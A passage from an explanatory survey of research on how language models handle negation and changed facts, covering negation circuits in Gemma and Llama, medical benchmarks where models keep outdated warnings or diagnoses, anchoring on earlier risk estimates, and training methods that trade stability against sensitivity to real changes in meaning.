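To test the last three steps, the researchers reset five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values from the original question. This undid 35% of the effect of negation, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons undid 2%. These components matter, but roughly two thirds of the effect remained.

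The neurons suppress the original answer as well as promoting an alternative. Doubling the change that negation causes in them lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by only 1.1, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original answer.

### Removing the negation direction

Adding "not" to a question changes the last token's vector in much the same way from one question to the next. Yoon and colleagues measured this change by subtracting the vector for the original question from the vector for the negated one, then averaged the changes over many questions. In one middle layer of Gemma 3 12B, the individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to this mean, out of a maximum of 1. At that layer, the vector therefore seems to carry a general signal of negation, but not yet a specific replacement such as "Paris".

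If the signal causes the answer to change, removing it should restore the original answer. The researchers subtracted the average difference from the last token's vector while the model processed a negated question. When they did this at one fixed layer, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. At the best layer, the figure was 49%. The later attention heads and neurons also behaved more as they had on the original question.

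The same operation had weaker effects in other models. It raised the share from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, and it had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B. However, moving the subtraction to an earlier layer of Llama and repeating it at each word of the answer undid about a fifth of the effect of negation on factual questions. A single negation direction therefore describes the Gemma models well, but it may not describe language models in general.

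### When suppression falls short

According to Yoon and colleagues, models answer the question by lowering the score of the original answer, "Madrid", raising the scores of a few favored alternatives and giving whichever answer then scores highest. A sensible alternative would be to retrieve "Madrid", exclude it and choose any other city. A model that did this would do better the more certain it was about Madrid.

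This can go wrong in two ways. First, negation may not lower the original answer's score enough. Suppose it takes 5 points off Madrid and brings Paris up to 8. If Madrid started at 12, it drops to 7 and the model answers "Paris", but if it started at 15, it drops only to 10 and the model still answers "Madrid". Second, the model's default alternative may be wrong. If the question is "What is not the capital of France?", that alternative, Paris, is the answer the model should avoid.

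When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the suppression still occurred but was weaker. The head that cut its attention from 36% to 9% in successful cases cut it only from 38% to 17% in failures. The same difference appeared between wordings of a single question, for example one with "not" that succeeded and one with "never" that failed. The original question and its answer were the same, so the wording of the negation must also affect how strong the suppression is.

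The researchers then strengthened the correction in cases where the model had repeated its original answer. Removing the information that the retrieval heads drew from words like "Spain" and doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 42% of Gemma 3 12B's repeated answers, and between 33% and 46% in three other models. An overly weak correction therefore explains many of the failures, but more than half of the repeated answers stayed the same in every model. Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a method that trains models to make a larger correction when they are more confident in the original answer.

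There is less evidence that strong support for the original answer *causes* the repetition. If it did, we might expect the retrieval heads to give that answer more support in the cases that later fail. The researchers checked four models and did not find this in any of them. In Gemma 3 4B, support was lower in the failures. The confidence may come from another part of the model, or a third factor, such as how common the question is, may cause both the confidence and the repetition.

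Further evidence comes from *model editing*, which changes a few of a model's parameters to replace one fact with another. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to state that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed in this way on four collections of facts. Even editing with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" led models to answer "English". The researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between a name and an answer, and the models then gave that answer with or without "not". Editing is much cruder than ordinary training, so models may handle facts they learned in the usual way differently.

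### A competing explanation: shortcuts in later layers

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute the repeated answer to a separate mechanism that overrides the correct one. They gave 648 pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", to six models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each pair, they compared the model's scores for a word that fits the first sentence, such as "frog", and a word that fits the second, such as "dog".

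The models preferred the right word in 92–97% of the sentences without negation, but in only 45–58% of those with it. The researchers also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction. If Δ is the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog", a pair counts as sensitive when

Δ(sentence with "not") > Δ(sentence without "not").

Sensitivity was 95–98%, so these models rarely ignore "not" altogether, although the measure counts a tiny shift in scores as much as a large one. Even a large shift can leave the answer unchanged. For example, a model might score "frog" 8 points above "dog" in the first sentence and 2 points above it in the second, and still complete the second sentence with "frog".

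To find out what kept "frog" a likely answer, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onward by letting each head attend only to the current token and the first one, which marks the start of the text and carries no information about the question. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 51% to 68%. Attention in the later layers had apparently been restoring "frog" as the answer because of its association with "amphibian". The researchers chose the best layer and measured the gain on the same sentences, which inflates the result, and even then about a third of the completions were wrong.

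This shortcut seems to form early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training and found that accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply, then recovered and leveled off. They take this as evidence that the final accuracy of about 50% comes from a systematic tendency to choose the associated word rather than from guessing.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

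According to both papers, "not" first changes the representation of the words it applies to, and the middle layers then carry the result to the last token. Both also find that models make the ruled-out answer less likely and alternatives more likely. Neither attributes models' failures to a complete inability to process negation.

Two studies differ over what models do with a "not" after detecting it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the main process is *construction*, in which the model builds a representation of the negated phrase. For "not a gas", the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Yoon and colleagues found that models adapted much less to the negated phrase and promoted the same few favored answers whatever the question excluded.

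Zhou and colleagues base their ranking of the two processes on a rough measure. They had another language model check the ten words that each of several layers promoted most, and it found something related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. It found words related to the ruled-out concept among the most suppressed words in just over 30%. Some matches could be accidental, since there were many words to check and the judging model's instructions offered "Remaining" as possible evidence of "not biodegradable". Suppression may also be harder to recognize in a list of words. The comparison gives some support for ranking construction above suppression, but it doesn't settle how much each process contributes.

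The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves obvious alternatives, solids and liquids, which a model can represent as a concept. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city, so a model has little to represent and may default to an answer that was already likely. The models also differed, with Zhou and colleagues testing models straight from their initial training and Yoon and colleagues testing versions trained further to follow instructions.

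The two explanations of failure are compatible, since a correction can be weak and later layers can also counteract it. No one appears to have tested both explanations on the same questions. Neither study shows what happens inside GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal values outside researchers cannot access.

A smaller study suggests caution in assigning fixed roles to particular components. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found that removing a few attention heads from that much older model sharply reduced its sensitivity to negation. On a second dataset, removing the same heads moved the measure in the opposite direction.

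### Are the questions too strange?

People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues told the model that screened their questions not to reject one merely for being unusual, so the test may partly measure how models respond to odd requests.

Models can answer a negated question very differently depending on its wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether 29 models could tell if conclusions about what is probable or certain follow from short statements, with written reasoning turned off where possible. It compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which literally have the same answer. Average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" and 34% with "not correct" and similar phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of "yes" answers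 rose from 24% to 85%. But people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and answer "yes" to mean that the statement is correct. The models may have understood the question the same way and been marked wrong for it.

A model could read the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake, though the question can't be an invitation to agree. The link with confidence also fits this explanation, because a mistake is more plausible when the rest of the question is familiar. Assuring models that the wording was correct made only a small difference on Yan and colleagues' altered puzzles, but Yoon and colleagues report no such test for their negated questions.

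Models also fail on more ordinary sentences. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is natural and unlikely to be read as a typo, yet the small models in Zhou and colleagues' test preferred the wrong word about half the time. In Hasan and colleagues' test, average accuracy fell from 71% to 58% when "Is it true that...?" became "Is it false that...?", which has no rhetorical reading. That drop is much smaller than the one with "not correct", so odd or ambiguous wording probably raises the measured failure rates but doesn't explain all of the failures.

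## Medical advice that stays the same when the patient's facts change

One number in a patient's record can change the correct medical advice as completely as adding the word "not" can. For example, one safety rule for older adults says doctors should reduce the dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, if the patient's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood, and when it is low, the drug can build up in the body.

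Hou and colleagues used this rule to write a question about a 73-year-old man with back pain and a clearance of 52 mL/min. The question is which of four painkillers he needs at a lower dose because of his kidneys. His clearance is above the threshold, so the answer is "None of the above". If it were 25 mL/min, the answer would be tramadol.

Lingshu-32B, a model with medical training, mentioned the clearance of 52 and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. But it then added that tramadol can accumulate in patients with moderate kidney impairment, and gave tramadol as its final answer. Hou and colleagues attribute the error to a general link the model had learned between tramadol and weak kidneys, which outweighed the number that should have settled the question. An estimate from earlier in a conversation can similarly outweigh new facts.

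### Testing whether a rule applies

The tramadol question comes from MedPIC-Bench, Hou and colleagues' set of 467 questions. In 284 of them, the model applies a rule to a patient whose facts stay the same. The other 183 involve a changed fact and include 89 minimal pairs. Models saw the two questions in each pair separately, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right options.

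The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the cases with a changed fact, and every model did worse on the second group. The two groups cover a different mix of rules, so harder questions could explain some of the gap. Pair accuracy avoids that problem because it compares two versions of the same case. It averaged 20.0%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.3%.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact that changed. Models averaged 84.5% when the fact was pregnancy, but 30.0% when a rule depended on the patient having a particular medical condition. Pregnancy often leads directly to a well-known warning. Models had more trouble when a fact narrowed or removed a warning.

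### Why a warning is harder to withdraw

Models averaged 57.7% on questions where the changed fact made a warning apply and 37.1% where it made the warning stop applying. Of the 28 models, 25 scored higher on the first kind of question.

| Model | Correct when the warning applies | Correct when it no longer applies | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
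| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |

A model can give a correct warning without using the patient's details. If it has learned that tramadol is risky for people with weak kidneys, it will name tramadol whenever a question mentions kidneys, and it will be right whenever the rule applies. When the patient's details show that the rule doesn't apply, the model has to base its answer on those details instead of the link it learned.

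Medical training does not remove this difficulty. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, did much better than the original on both kinds of question, but the gap between the two kinds stayed above 40 points. Training on more medical text may strengthen a model's associations between drugs and risks without teaching it when each warning doesn't apply.

When models failed to withdraw a warning, they mentioned the changed fact in their rationales in 85.6% of cases but selected the same drugs as before in 69.8%.

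The question format may explain part of the difference. When a warning stops applying, the right answer is often "None of the above", which models may be less likely to choose. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% when medical exam questions were rewritten to make "None of the above" correct. Asking which painkiller "requires dose reduction" also suggests that one of them does. But format can't fully explain Lingshu-32B's error, because the model identified "None of the above" as correct before it changed its answer.

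An unnecessary warning can harm a patient by depriving them of treatment. Other painkillers had not controlled the man's back pain, and a lower dose of tramadol might not either.

### Diagnoses that outlast the evidence

Models also keep a diagnosis after the evidence for it is removed. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 minimal pairs covering 49 diseases. They started from cases with two almost equally probable diagnoses, replaced the evidence favoring the first with evidence for the second, and changed nothing else. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% valid.

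In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and a relative has had a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). In the original, the man has also had a pneumothorax, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the edited version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

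The repeat rate is the paper's "Bias Trap Rate". The last column below is calculated from the other published figures. Among pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly, it gives the share on which the model switched to the correct new diagnosis.

| Model | Correct on original | Pair accuracy | Repeat rate | Switched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
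| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the old diagnosis over the new one, which guessing would not explain. A model that narrowed every case to the right two diagnoses and picked one at random would repeat its answer half the time, so guessing could produce a repeat rate near 50%. But that model would also switch correctly half the time, whereas GPT-5 did so in 29% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%.

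Some bias toward the old diagnosis is understandable, because the unedited details still fit it. The young man still smokes and has a relative who had a collapsed lung. A doctor would probably order a scan before settling on either diagnosis, but the test counts only one as correct.

In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning left out the decisive fact. In the rest, the reasoning mentioned the fact but either made too little use of it or explained it away. GPT-5 itself classified the errors, and human experts checked a sample.

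Chen, Zhu and colleagues' results give little support to their argument that more capable models are more prone to this failure because they have learned stronger expectations. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, had the highest repeat rate at 66.1%, although GPT-5 was better at diagnosing the originals. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

They also built a system around the model Qwen3-32B that checks each candidate diagnosis against the evidence expected if that diagnosis were correct. Pair accuracy rose from 11.9% to 24.2%, mostly because the system diagnosed many more of the original cases correctly. Among the originals diagnosed correctly, the share followed by a correct switch rose only from about 29% to 35%.

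### The pull of an earlier estimate

Both tests presented each version of a case to the models separately. In a hospital, a model might assess the same patient every few hours with its previous assessment included in the input. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tests how this affects a model's estimates. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, models were asked how likely each patient was to need one within the next day.

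They first ran the main model, Qwen3-8B, with and without its previous assessment. Including the assessment made 46.2% of the later estimates less accurate and 30.3% more accurate, while the rest were equally accurate. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. It also grew in the other seven models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, though by as little as 0.4 points in some.

In these results, the effect of the earlier estimate is mixed with that of the patient's changing condition. Zeng and Zhang therefore kept the patient's current data fixed and replaced the earlier estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the rest of the earlier assessment blank. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26.2 points on average. In a second group of patients, where the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure,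 the increase was 24.5 points.

A doctor may reasonably give weight to a colleague's earlier judgment, which might reflect something missing from the notes. In this test, though, every patient received all five figures in turn, so the figure carried no information about the patient. The average error was 59 points when the figure pointed in the wrong direction and 33 when it pointed in the right one.

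This is not undersensitivity in the strict sense, because the model's output changed while the evidence stayed the same. But an estimate that leans on the past has less room to respond to the present. The new estimate rose by about 3 points for every 10 points added to the earlier one, roughly as if the model gave the old number 30% of the weight. Suppose a patient's risk was 80%, and the current data alone would now support 20%. A model that mixed the two in those proportions would report

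0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%,

nearly double what the data support. This is a simplified picture, and the real model did not follow so neat a formula. For instance, showing it its own earlier assessment raised its estimates by 9.5 points on average.

### The same model does respond to new evidence

In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier assessment fixed and changed the patient's new breathing measurements. A "subtle" worsening raised the breathing rate by 4 breaths a minute, lowered blood oxygen saturation by 2 percentage points and raised the flow of extra oxygen by 1 liter a minute. A "strong" worsening changed these measurements by 14, 7 and 4, respectively. Improvements changed them in the opposite direction.

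| Strength of change | Worsening: average change in estimated risk | Improvement: average change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Qwen3-8B raised its estimate in at least 97% of the cases that worsened and lowered it in 87–92% of those that improved. Stronger evidence almost always moved the estimate at least as far as weaker evidence did. When the researchers repeated the old measurements, the estimate did not change 97% of the time. These results matter as much as the 26-point effect of the invented estimates. The model generally responds to evidence in the right direction, but an arbitrary earlier number also influences its final estimate.

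Bad news moved the estimates further than good news, which resembles the difficulty of withdrawing a drug warning. Part of the reason is arithmetic. An estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang corrected for this by dividing each change by the room available. If *P* is the earlier estimate and Δ the change, both in percentage points, they compared

Δ_worse / (100 − *P*) with −Δ_better / *P*.

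After this correction, the response to strong evidence was still greater for worsening than for improvement, by an average of 0.158 on a scale where 1 means using all the available room. For subtle evidence, the response was slightly greater for improvement.

The remaining imbalance is less clearly a mistake. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 96% can lose 7 points but can't gain 7, so some of the "strong" improvements must have been smaller than the matching deteriorations. Even changes of equal size may not be equally informative about whether a patient will need a ventilator. The study has a reference judgment for which direction an estimate should move, but not for how far.

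### Accepting a revision only when the measurements agree

Two cautionary prompts slightly weakened the earlier estimate's influence on Qwen3-8B, but neither reduced the average error. Instructing the model to assess the current data before looking at its earlier assessment weakened that influence by 1.4 points. Warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated weakened the influence by 1.3 points but increased the average error by 0.4 points.

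Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). It works as follows:

1. The model makes one estimate from the current data alone, *P*_ind, and another that also takes its earlier assessment into account, *P*_long.
2. The rule compares up to seven breathing and blood measurements with their previous values. Each one that has clearly worsened scores +1, each that has clearly improved scores −1, and the rest score 0. The total is *C*.
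3. The rule keeps *P*_long only if *C* is at least *k* points from zero and has the same sign as *P*_long − *P*_ind. Otherwise it uses *P*_ind.

Suppose *P*_ind is 40%, *P*_long is 55% and *k* is 2. If oxygen saturation has dropped and the patient needs more supplemental oxygen, *C* is +2, and the rule keeps 55%. If both have improved, *C* is −2, and the rule returns to 40%.

Without the rule, when seeing the earlier assessment changed accuracy, it made it worse 60.4% of the time. With *k* = 2, this figure fell to 46.9%, but the rule kept *P*_long for only 5.63% of the estimates. With *k* = 3, it fell to 41.6%, and the rule kept *P*_long for 1.68%. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left the figure near 60%, so the measurements help identify the better revisions.

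In practice, the rule almost always discards the earlier assessment. Even with *k* = 2, the rule's average error was no lower than that of a model that never saw its earlier assessments. For this task, the simplest remedy is to leave earlier assessments out of the prompt, though that would not suit a system that has to follow a patient through a long illness.

Other weaknesses limit what the study can establish about better models. Qwen3-8B was a poor forecaster to begin with. It scored 0.545 at telling patients who would soon need a ventilator from those who would not, on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also switched off its written reasoning, and they tested invented estimates and altered measurements only on this model.

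### Earlier answers in longer exchanges

Larger models also repeat wrong answers attributed to them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them. Accuracy on geometry problems fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When seven smaller models answered difficult science questions, 45–87% of their wrong answers matched the inserted one after two repetitions, and 75–99% did after ten. The researchers had picked the inserted answers at random from the wrong options, so the matches were not just errors the models would have made anyway.

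A model's early diagnosis can also affect which facts it collects during a medical consultation. *CLIMB* (2026) examined simulated consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. A separate check, which never saw the model's hypotheses, estimated how strongly the collected evidence supported each condition. The condition suggested by the opening complaint began 8 points ahead and finished 16 points ahead, although the second figure is uncertain (range 2 to 29). The model had asked questions that favored its first diagnosis, so the evidence it collected also favored that diagnosis.

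In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models with a wrong diagnosis received a new fact 330 times and were still wrong afterward in 272 cases. This is weaker evidence that models ignore new facts than a minimal pair would give, because not every new fact would have been enough to correct the diagnosis, and some models may have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another.

Models can also change their answers too readily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing an answer made models more confident in it and more resistant to changing it, but that they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that models abandoned correct diagnoses after being shown other people's opinions, without any new clinical evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger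 models overreacted as evidence accumulated, including in a task about how urgently patients needed care.

Models don't always answer from learned medical knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence, and they often followed it even though it was misleading. Models may rely on a passage because it is presented as evidence, but overlook a kidney reading in a patient's history because nothing marks it as decisive. No one appears to have tested this explanation directly.

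### From test cases to patients

MedPIC-Bench and MedEinst use invented patients and questions with fixed answers, and Zeng and Zhang use old records. None of the models' answers reached a patient, so these studies measure errors rather than harm.

Normand and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on the records of 277 patients of Britain's National Health Service. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but also about 17% of those who had none. It was fully correct for only 46.9% of patients, meaning that it identified all their problems and proposed the right action. Failures to reason about context outnumbered factual errors six to one, and one common failure was applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. This study was also retrospective, and a single clinician judged the results. The researchers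 deliberately included many complex cases, so the rates don't describe a typical clinic.

Whether such errors harm patients depends on how clinicians use the advice. Normand and colleagues also describe a trial of 39,849 clinic visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to a tool built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and the trial detected no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Patients' reports of their outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups.

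## How training for stability can make models ignore real changes, and how to repair it

Developers can train a model to give the same answer when someone rewords a question. This reduces oversensitivity, but the model may also learn to keep its answer when the question's meaning changes.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw an extreme case of this when they trained MedGemma 4B to answer paraphrased yes-or-no questions consistently. For the same chest X-ray, "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" should get the same answer. At first, their training rewarded only agreement between the two answers. The model learned to say "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

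They then added a reward for being right. Let *p* and *p′* be the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" for the two wordings, and let *y* be the correct answer. The new training minimizes

½ [KL(*p* ‖ *p′*) + KL(*p′* ‖ *p*)] − λ [log *p(y)* + log *p′(y)*].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The first bracket penalizes disagreement and the second penalizes wrong answers, with λ setting the balance. With λ = 1, the share of test questions on which a rewording flipped the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On a Spanish X-ray collection not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

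The accuracy term forces the model to use the X-ray, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to a small change in the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan traced one flipped answer partly to an internal feature that also separates questions about whether a condition is present from questions about ruling it out. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" normally have opposite answers, so training that weakens this feature could remove a distinction the model needs. The researchers tested the trained model only on rewordings, not on changes in meaning like this one.

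### Similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning

To train a model for stability, developers have to decide which edits should leave its output unchanged. A simple approach is to require the same output for every input within a fixed distance of the original. For text, that distance could be the number of changed words.

The Quora questions about analog and digital systems show why this fails. Turning "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" into its duplicate, "What's the main difference between digital and analog?", takes four one-word changes. Reversing the question's meaning takes only one, replacing "difference" with "sameness", so any limit on word changes that allows the paraphrase also allows the antonym.

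Measuring the distance between a model's internal vectors may not reveal whether meaning has changed. Models learn these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close together. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, by default, models' internal values group prompts by shared wording rather than by meaning.

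Tramèr and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let *ε\*(x)* be the distance from an input *x* to the nearest input with a different correct output. Suppose a developer makes the model stable within a distance *ε* of *x*.

- If *ε* ≤ *ε\*(x)*, the model can still change its output after harmless edits that lie farther away, so it may remain oversensitive.
- If *ε* > *ε\*(x)*, the model has to give the same output to at least one input whose correct output is different, so it is undersensitive.

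In the Quora example, *ε\** is one word and the harmless paraphrase is four words away, so no choice of *ε* avoids both errors. A better distance measure would help, but they proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a model that solves the task.

### Provably stable and wrong

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image collection on which researchers had made models strongly resistant to small changes. They altered images until the images showed different digits, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

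Their algorithm compared each digit with the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used the differences to edit the original. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the images, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. When the edits could change each pixel's brightness by up to 40% of the full range, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

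On successful automatic edits of this kind, an ordinary model matched people's new label 51% of the time, compared with 8–27% for five models built to resist small changes. On edits that altered only a few pixels, the ordinary model matched people's label 80% of the time and the resistant models 27–58%. Some of these edits were larger than a given model was designed to withstand, but even models trained to tolerate only very small changes in brightness did worse than the ordinary one.

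For 87% of the test images, another model was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label under any brightness change of up to 40% per pixel. On the 100 automatic edits, it kept the original label 96 times and agreed with people 63 times. Because it gave a new label only four times, at least 59 of those 63 agreements must have been on images that people still saw as the original digit. On the handmade edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same, including on images where it should have changed.

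All of these resistant models labelled unedited digits as people did about 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified task that has two important features:

- *x*₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the correct label.
- *x*₂ is +1 or −1. It nearly always matches the label in the tidied data used for training and testing, but hardly ever helps to predict it elsewhere.

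An edit slightly larger than ½ can reverse *x*₁ and therefore the correct label, but reversing *x*₂ takes an edit larger than 1. A model that uses only *x*₂ is accurate on the tidied data and withstands edits of up to 0.99. It appears very robust because it ignores *x*₁, the feature that determines the correct label.

Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier proposed a remedy for networks that can run backwards. A second classifier tries to predict the label from the values the network does not use, and training penalizes the network when this classifier succeeds. In the simplified task, the classifier would find *x*₁ among the unused values, so the network would have to start using it.

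Tramèr and colleagues tried a more common method, training on digits that they had also rotated and shifted. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large brightness changes still did worse than the ordinary model. Handwritten digits are a very simple test, and the experiments date from 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern systems. The argument about distance applies to any task where a small edit can change the answer.

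### Synonym training made older models miss antonyms

In 2022, Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They then used SAFER, a training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms without changing the correct label.

They tested the models with two attacks. The synonym attack can replace any number of words and succeeds if the model's output changes. The antonym attack replaces one word and succeeds if the output stays the same.

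SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate on BERT from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 63%. On RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10%, while the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's accuracy on unedited sentences hardly changed, and RoBERTa's fell by less than 2 points. A developer who tested only accuracy and resistance to the synonym attack would probably have considered the training a success.

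The researchers did not have people check that every antonym changed the correct label. In some "successful" antonym attacks, the model was probably right to keep its answer, so the attack success rates may be too high. The increases in these rates after training are more reliable, because the same antonym lists and assumptions applied before and after.

Even in these models, the trade-off depended on the edit and the training method. When the researchers added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on the sentence task. A2T, another method of training against synonym attacks, cut the synonym attack's success rate on BERT to 22% on the sentence task without making the antonym attack more successful. On the Quora questions, it made both attacks on BERT less successful.

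### Training on both kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses synonyms and antonyms together. For each input *x* with correct label *y*, it creates a version *x*_f with synonyms and a version *x*_o with an antonym. The *pairwise* form of the method minimizes

−log *f(y | x)* + *α* *d(x, x*_f*)* + *β* max(0, *m* − *d(x, x*_o*)*).

The terms work as follows:

- −log *f(y | x)* is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The paper prints this term without its minus sign, which would reward wrong answers.
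- *d(x, x*_f*)* is the distance between the model's internal vectors for the original and the synonym version. Including it trains the model to represent the two alike.
- max(0, *m* − *d(x, x*_o*)*) penalizes the model if the antonym version lies within a distance *m* of the original. Beyond that distance, the penalty is zero.
- *α* and *β* set how much each kind of edit counts.

The *triplet* form compares the two distances directly and minimizes

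−log *f(y | x)* + *λ* max(0, *d(x, x*_f*)* + *m* − *d(x, x*_o*)*).

Suppose *m* is 1, the synonym version is 0.3 from the original and the antonym version is only 0.1 from it. The penalty, before multiplying by *λ*, is 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.2. If training changes these distances to 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.8 for the antonym version, the penalty falls to 0.3. The method is meant to correct a distance measure that puts antonyms too close.

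The table gives the attacks' success rates on BERT, where lower is better. Its figures for ordinary training differ slightly from those above because the paper gives different numbers in its text and tables.

| Training | Sentence task: antonyms | Sentence task: synonyms | Quora: antonyms | Quora: synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 37% | 45% | 21% |
| A2T | 57% | 22% | 36% | 15% |
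| SAFER | 63% | 11% | 50% | 5% |
| Balanced (triplet) | 34% | 26% | 16% | 16% |

Balanced training protected models against both attacks better than ordinary training did, with almost no change in accuracy on unedited inputs. But the synonym attack succeeded two to three times as often as it did with SAFER. RoBERTa's results on the sentence task were similar, with attack success rates of 33% for antonyms and 28% for synonyms.

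The gain on antonyms may be overstated because the training and test edits came from the same antonym lists. Any change in the output also counted as resisting the antonym attack, even if the new label was wrong. A model that had only learned to change its answer when it saw a listed antonym would do well on this test.

### Larger corrections for confident answers

Lists of antonyms don't help with a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon and colleagues found that "not" often lowers the original answer's score by too little, so they designed a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that negation already causes in the model's scores, or *logits*, and trains the model to produce the resulting scores.

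Let *s(x)* be the unmodified model's scores for every possible first token of its answer to the original question, and *s(x*_neg*)* its scores for the negated question. The target scores are

*s̃* = *s(x)* + *β* [*s(x*_neg*)* − *s(x)*], with *β* ≥ 1.

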